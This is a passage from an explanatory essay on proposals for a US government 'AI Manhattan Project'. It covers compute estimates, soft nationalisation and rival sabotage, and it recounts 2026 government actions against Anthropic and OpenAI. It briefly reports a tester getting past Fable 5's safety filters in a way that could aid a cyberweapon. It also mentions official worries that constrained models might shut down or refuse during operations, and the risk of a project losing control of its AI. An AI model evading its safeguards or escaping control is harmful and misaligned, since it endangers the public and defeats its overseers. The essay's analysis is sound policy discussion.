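| Gain from using less precise numbers | Twice the speed |

Three years of purchases count as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the first year's prices, because each dollar buys more speed later on. The total is:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to American customers. If the project took over most of these chips, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the computation used in the largest training run then known and 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They expected a project to reach this scale by the end of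 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

The second method assumes that companies will buy most of the chips anyway, at about $230 billion a year, and that the government would mainly bring those chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the project four or five times as much computing power as the largest single developer. The computing power used for the biggest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would save roughly one year. The project could gain this much only by merging competitors, which a spending programme like Genesis does not do.

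Public spending in 2026 was far below the assumed level. Even if the government spent all of Genesis's $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 4% of the equivalent figure for the Manhattan Project and 2% of the figure for Apollo. Private companies would still be paying for frontier AI development.

Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and note that companies planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. But they seem to assume that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its full power. Chips waiting for data still use a good deal of electricity. At full power, the same chips would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity.

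They also suggest that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition electricity from existing plants, but the act no longer allows requisitioning. Officials could still use priority orders to move a project to the front of the queue for turbines.

Berg and Ho also acknowledge other obstacles. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could prompt a national project while cutting off its chip supply. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and more money does not always speed up those experiments. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what a very determined government could have done starting in 2025, and some of the time it assumed has already passed.

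### Most military technologies stayed private

Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast have pointed out that his reasoning would have predicted Manhattan Projects for many other technologies. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, and a country without them would be helpless against one that had them. Yet private companies developed and still supply most of these technologies, and the government is a customer, often not the largest.

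A government can usually keep a weapon secret by controlling only the last steps in making it. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but nobody can build one from these without the blueprints and the engineers, so the Air Force doesn't need to control power stations. If AI is a general input like electricity, and becomes militarily useful only when combined with secret data and special tools, the armed forces can buy it from companies and guard the data and tools.

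The microchip fits this argument well, since the government never needed to own the manufacturers even when it was almost their only customer. The internet partly fits too. The Defense Department paid for its early development but did not keep control of it.

The reply is that frontier AI has a choke point that electricity lacked. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but the result is a file, and a rival that steals a copy skips the most expensive step. Stolen training methods would also let the rival make its next model with fewer chips. On this view, the model resembles enriched uranium, which is very hard to make but easy to use once someone has it.

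This reply is a good reason to expect tight government control over chips and security. It is a weaker reason to expect government ownership, because the government already restricts chip exports without owning the chipmakers. Model weights also lose their value within months as better models appear, whereas enriched uranium keeps its value for decades.

However, the comparison with electricity has become less convincing since 2024. It depended on customers having to add a great deal to a model before it could do anything dangerous. An AI agent that can break into a well-defended network by itself needs very little added, so the company that trained it holds something close to a finished weapon. Officials will probably worry more about a model's ability to hack than its ability to write contracts.

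### Control without ownership

The forecast of soft nationalisation, published soon after Aschenbrenner's essay, predicts that national security concerns will lead the government to intervene but that it is unlikely to take over the companies. It lists thirteen groups of measures officials could use, including monitoring a company's daily work, vetting its staff, limiting its customers, setting security rules and buying its shares. Officials would add measures as their concerns grew and turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

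The main reason to doubt that there will be an AI Manhattan Project is the cost and disruption it would cause. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the AI industry, and companies such as Google had built their models into the rest of their business. Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion in 2024. The government would have to pay for whatever it seized, and a seizure could sharply lower the share prices that many Americans' savings depend on.

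Earlier takeovers support the case against expecting an AI Manhattan Project. The US government bought radio stations but gave back the much more valuable telephone network, and it already owned most of what the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved for it. AI companies could also go to court, as the steelmakers did in 1952.

One response is that these obstacles would hold only if the government's concern stayed at an ordinary level. If the government came to believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could determine the future of civilisation, it would find the money and pass the laws. Its control might then become so complete that it hardly mattered who owned the shares. The forecast's defenders reply that officials are unlikely to go from normal regulation to full nationalisation in a couple of months, and they expect officials to try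 lighter measures for several years first.

Events since 2024 look more like soft nationalisation than like a single project. But the soft nationalisation forecast is much easier to satisfy, because it lists thirteen groups of measures and almost anything the government does to an AI company counts in its favour. It would be more useful if it predicted which measures would come first, or what would make officials stop.

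### What rivals might do

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would try to stop the United States from building superintelligence. They imagine the commission's project as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, with many Chinese citizens among its top researchers. China could spy on it, pay or blackmail insiders to damage the model, launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

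"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War. Each side would know that the other could wreck a bid for dominance, so neither would try.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence. They assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China has as much reason to stop an American project as America has to start one. China would hold back only if it did not realise what was at stake, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. A project this large would be very hard to hide. Even if it succeeded, the project could lose control of its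 AI or give the people in charge so much power that democracy would not survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. Some invented scores show the difference. Give a country 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then:

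score from holding back = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

score from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when p is above one half, so inspections that made each country more confident that the other would hold back could prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, racing would always score higher, and inspections would not help unless a country that broke the agreement also faced punishment. The argument depends on leaders believing that winning would be dangerous for the winner too, which many supporters of a race do not believe.

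History only partly supports the prediction of sabotage. The Allies attacked the Norwegian heavy water plant, but they were already at war with Germany. The Soviet Union learned of the bomb project in 1941 and chose to steal its secrets and build its own bomb. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but did not do it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, is a better precedent for what they have in mind.

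An unwise project could still happen, as governments have raced on bad information before. If China fears American superintelligence, it also has reason to fear a version built by a private company. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the efforts of large companies as several AI Manhattan Projects already under way. The government might get more involved to protect these efforts from sabotage.

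*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war.

### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner sees a proper chain of command as one of the main attractions of a government project. He thinks it would be reckless to let a company's chief executive control the most powerful weapon in the world. Elected governments control armies within limits set by courts, laws and the habits of military officers.

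Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, agrees that it is dangerous for one person to hold such power, but points out that American nuclear weapons pose the same problem, because the president alone can order their use. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. Moving AI from a company to the government might therefore replace one powerful individual with another.

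The Manhattan Project had few checks. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that it bypassed Congress, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leading officials of an AI version.

Gibbons also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons hides how AI is likely to do harm. A president who launches a missile causes the damage directly, whereas a chief executive who releases a model gives millions of people an ability that some of them may later use to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. A government project might reduce this danger by releasing less, but it would then have to decide which civilian uses to allow, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

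Hatz's review is more sympathetic to the comparison. Hatz acknowledges that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, and involves private companies more, but finds that researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI, provided they understand why it would not.

### What a centralised project would require

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could more safely bring AGI development under its direct control, without taking a view on whether it should. The legal basis might be the Defense Production Act. Officials could place priority orders with companies and control the distribution of computing capacity, leaving too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. The government would not need to own the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that lawyers dispute whether the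 act grants such broad powers.

The design has seven parts:

- rules for reporting dangerous abilities quickly, with protection for staff who disagree or blow the whistle
- procedures for pausing the work
- a board with the power to block decisions
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a division that follows rival countries' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises
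- research into ways of checking that countries keep any agreement to limit AI
- limits on how far AI systems may carry out the project's own research

Any member of the technical staff who saw signs of extreme danger could stop a training run by telling one designated person. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. The staff member would then have to justify the halt to more senior people, for example by reporting to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. The board would have the final say on whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt.

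The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal authority. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before each of four steps: training a model, refining it, using it internally and giving it access to more systems. Each time, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and the absence of known problems would not be enough.

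The wartime project set at least one limit of this kind. When physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high, and calculations put the risk below that. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing evidence of safety may not exist for very advanced systems, and concludes that the AI project would probably have to pause in that case.

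A government that had started an AI Manhattan Project to beat China would find it very difficult to stop. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept going even after they learned that there was no German bomb.

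## What the US government did to AI companies in 2026

By late 2026 the US government had excluded Anthropic from military work, made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a public release. It had not taken over any AI company or merged several into a national project. Officials used procurement rules, export controls and informal requests, and each step resembled something the government had tried before.

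| Date (2026) | Government action | Legal instrument | Closest earlier form |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Excludes Anthropic's Claude models from military systems | Supply-chain-risk designations under two laws | The Navy's threats to radio makers in the First World War |
| 2 June | Invites companies to submit new models for review | Executive order, voluntary for companies | The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers from 1981 |
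| 12 June | Bars foreigners from using two Anthropic models | Export-control letter | Export licences for encryption |
| 26 June | Has OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | None (an informal request) | The NSA's request to Xerox in 1989 |

### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

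In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

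On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Trump banned the company from the whole government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

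The Pentagon punished a supplier by refusing to buy from it, which is the opposite of a priority order. The radio makers that the Navy threatened in the First World War gave in, and the Navy got its equipment, but Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon gave up a product it had wanted to use more freely.

The Pentagon may have gained more from the effect on other companies. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of its contract.

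### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

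On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas stressed Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

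Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but do not let it cut Anthropic off from those contractors' other business. The Pentagon, like any customer, may refuse a product that it thinks could fail at a critical moment, but it could have ended the contract without declaring Anthropic a security risk. Other suppliers now know that refusing a contract term may bring the same label. Truman lost the steel mills because no statute authorised the seizure, whereas the appeals court found that a statute did authorise Hegseth's action.

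On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

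### Companies hold back their own models

In April, while the dispute was in the courts, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and said it was too powerful for immediate public release. According to the think tank Third Way, Anthropic and OpenAI gave only selected companies and organisations access to their latest models, so that those groups could fix weaknesses in their own software sooner.

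Szilard's 1939 plan similarly limited sharing to a few cooperating laboratories. But he wanted to hide that a chain reaction might be possible, whereas Anthropic publicly announced what its model could do. Rival developers could not copy the model from the announcement, but they learned that such a model was possible. The companies also needed to withhold their models only until their partners had repaired the software, while the physicists had to keep their secret until the war ended.

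The incentives differ too. A physicist who delayed a paper risked losing credit for a discovery, while a company that delays a model loses sales but can still charge selected customers for access and may gain a reputation for having the most powerful product. Some restraint also protects the company from competitors. Anthropic's later model Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it from helping with tasks relevant to developing frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. These may slow dangerous research, but they make it harder for a rival to use Anthropic's product to catch up.

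Neither group found it easy to show more restraint unless others did the same. Joliot's team published in 1939 partly because it feared that others would publish first. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but that it would not pause alone, because without worldwide coordination a slowdown would let the "least cautious" developers catch up. The physicists solved this problem in 1940 with a committee that most American journals obeyed. By then, the war had already silenced their colleagues in Europe. AI companies have no such committee, and their Chinese competitors would have no reason to obey an American one.

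With both the atomic bomb and AI, the people with the knowledge also got the government involved. Szilard and Einstein did so deliberately. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order on AI to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos.

### The June order on early access

Trump had planned to sign the order in May, with AI executives in the Oval Office. According to Lawfare, he cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that a voluntary review might turn into a licensing system.

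Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order. It gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft. The new version also included a clause disclaiming any mandate, according to the legal site Just Security.

Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, officials test a model's hacking abilities by a classified method, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

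The order set no penalty for companies that declined to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers opt out or if the review is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract spies and hackers.

The new scheme is more like the wartime censorship of physics than the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, which weakened as publishing became easier. It needs the cooperation of only a few companies, just as the wartime censorship relied on a handful of editors who could hold back nearly all the important papers. These companies also depend on the government for contracts and export permissions, so they have more to lose by refusing than professors did.

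Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. At the time, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered a related model, Mythos 5, only to organisations it had vetted. The two models have the same underlying design, but Fable 5 has filters that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 runs without some of them (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours on the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the filters.

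On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The Commerce Department's letter arrived two days later, at 5:21 p.m. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

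The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable 5's filters in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the tester had used a narrow method to find a few minor software flaws. It also said the government had known about them before the launch and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

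The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which makes the order harder to explain by the danger alone. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. But a successful attack on the filters would still have been a reasonable cause for concern, even if officials were also retaliating against the company.

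### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence and without public rule-making, that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain.

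Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology was not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

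The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reverse-engineer it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model a controlled release when the possibility of reverse engineering does not make software one.

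The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself covered nearly every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

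The encryption controls of the 1990s are the nearest precedent. Netscape could comply with them by selling a weaker browser abroad, but Anthropic had no practical way to offer Fable 5 only to Americans. Officials could not recall an encryption program once someone had posted it online. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, so officials could cut off access to the model worldwide within hours by sending one letter to one company. The same letter would have had little effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

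The order could also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the weaknesses that worried the government. Briggs had created the same problem in 1940, when he wanted to hold a meeting about uranium without Szilard and Fermi.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls, and restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

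Anthropic made several commitments, including giving its government partners access to models before release. The Decoder reports that it also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and began a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

These look like sensible precautions, and Anthropic had already supported more government oversight. But it negotiated while the government was keeping its best products off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence that it would have chosen these terms freely.

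### OpenAI accepts a request

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the government had vetted the partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

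The government used no legal instrument in its request to OpenAI. The NSA's similar request to Xerox in 1989 failed because outsiders already had copies of the paper, but OpenAI had not yet released anything that the public could copy. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose its two best models, and it had little reason to test what would happen if it refused.

### A licence without a licensing law

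When Trump signed the order, a contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. On 26 June the same contributor wrote that events had confirmed this. Adam Conner reaches the same conclusion in his Center for American Progress article. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

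Most of the evidence for a settled system comes from two cases in one month, but those cases give a company good reason to ask permission before its next release. Government testing before the launch had not protected Anthropic, so a company cannot be sure that joining the voluntary review is enough.

The administration finished the details of the review in early August but did not publish them. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's site, only participating companies would see them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The details were still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

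Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to justify, because a developer or an attacker could use the details to get around them, but keeping the rest of the procedure from the public is much harder to justify. Conner gives the examples of a government that chooses one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and excludes the other, or that delays one company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened, and he accepts that the restrictions on Mythos 5 may have been legitimate.

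Congress required licences for radio in 1927 and for nuclear reactors in 1954, both through laws that companies could read. The AI arrangement is more like the encryption rules that an appeals court rejected in Bernstein's case, where the judges objected to officials' almost unlimited discretion. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But courts have nothing to rule on when a company complies with an informal request.

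Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the decision. Amodei had asked for something similar before the letter arrived.

Critics have also compared the review with China's system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the Chinese government can block AI products and restrict what they say. It fears that an American administration could use its control over releases to win similar concessions. The American interventions in June concerned hacking rather than speech, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check what officials ask for.

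### Offers of a public stake

In the same weeks, politicians and companies began discussing public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Lichtenberg attributes the change partly to Trump's supporters, who were increasingly worried about job losses and the power of a few technology executives.

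Altman had discussed a much smaller idea, giving the government 5% of OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In Moon's account of the same report, Altman proposed that all the leading AI companies give up 5%. He had also talked with Sanders in the preceding weeks.

It is less clear whether Anthropic discussed a government stake. In early June, Thierer cited reports that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring stakes or sharing profits. But a source told Reuters in early July that Anthropic and the White House had not talked about a stake. Both reports could be accurate if the earlier discussions with Anthropic were only about sharing profits. No agreement with any of the companies had become public by early December.

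The proposals differ in how much money they would give the public and how much control they would give the government. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, and a 50% stake would be worth nearly $1,500 for each American. The 50% stake would also give the government enough votes to control the company, unless the law limited how it could use them. A 5% stake on terms like those for Intel would give it almost no formal control.

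The government did not need shares to control releases, since it obtained Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's delay without owning any part of either company. A stake might even make officials less willing to restrict a dangerous model, because the public would lose money too.

### Arguments about public ownership

Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer argues that any form of government ownership would damage competition. He writes that markets reveal which ideas work because many companies try different ones, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulations.

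This is a strong argument against Sanders's plan, which would have the government own half of several rival companies, and it might not want them to compete too hard. The argument is weaker against a small passive stake, which would not require officials to choose between technical approaches. The history of microchips also complicates it, because in the 1960s the government chose which new technology to support by buying nearly all the early chips, and a competitive private industry grew from those orders.

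In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. They argued that AI, like nuclear technology, can be both useful and catastrophic, that a few companies could turn their economic power into political power, and that the public paid for much of the research and produced the data behind the models. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasons in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing.

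Khanna replies that AI cannot be fenced off like a reactor, because it is code and know-how that has already spread to universities, open-source projects and millions of laptops. He also expects state-owned laboratories to be slower and less inventive. But he accepts that the nuclear comparison is partly valid for the most capable models, and he would limit the debate to them. His point about laptops applies to models anyone can download, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a government can still control access to the newest models, at least until others catch up.

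The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants the government to seize advanced AI companies without paying their owners, and describes the technology as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He thinks a democratic public should not have to guess whether these companies are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors. He also objects to a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model only if the expected harm exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

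Ackerman is right that the public knows too little about what happens inside the companies. But disclosure rules and independent testing would address that more directly than ownership would, and the government has kept its own review of the companies' models secret.

Ackerman's legal route would not work either, because the Defense Production Act, which he names as the way to take control, no longer allows requisitioning. When the government took over railways, telephones and atomic patents, it paid the owners, though sometimes late or too little. During the First World War, it came closest to what Ackerman proposes when it confiscated German chemical patents from citizens of an enemy country.
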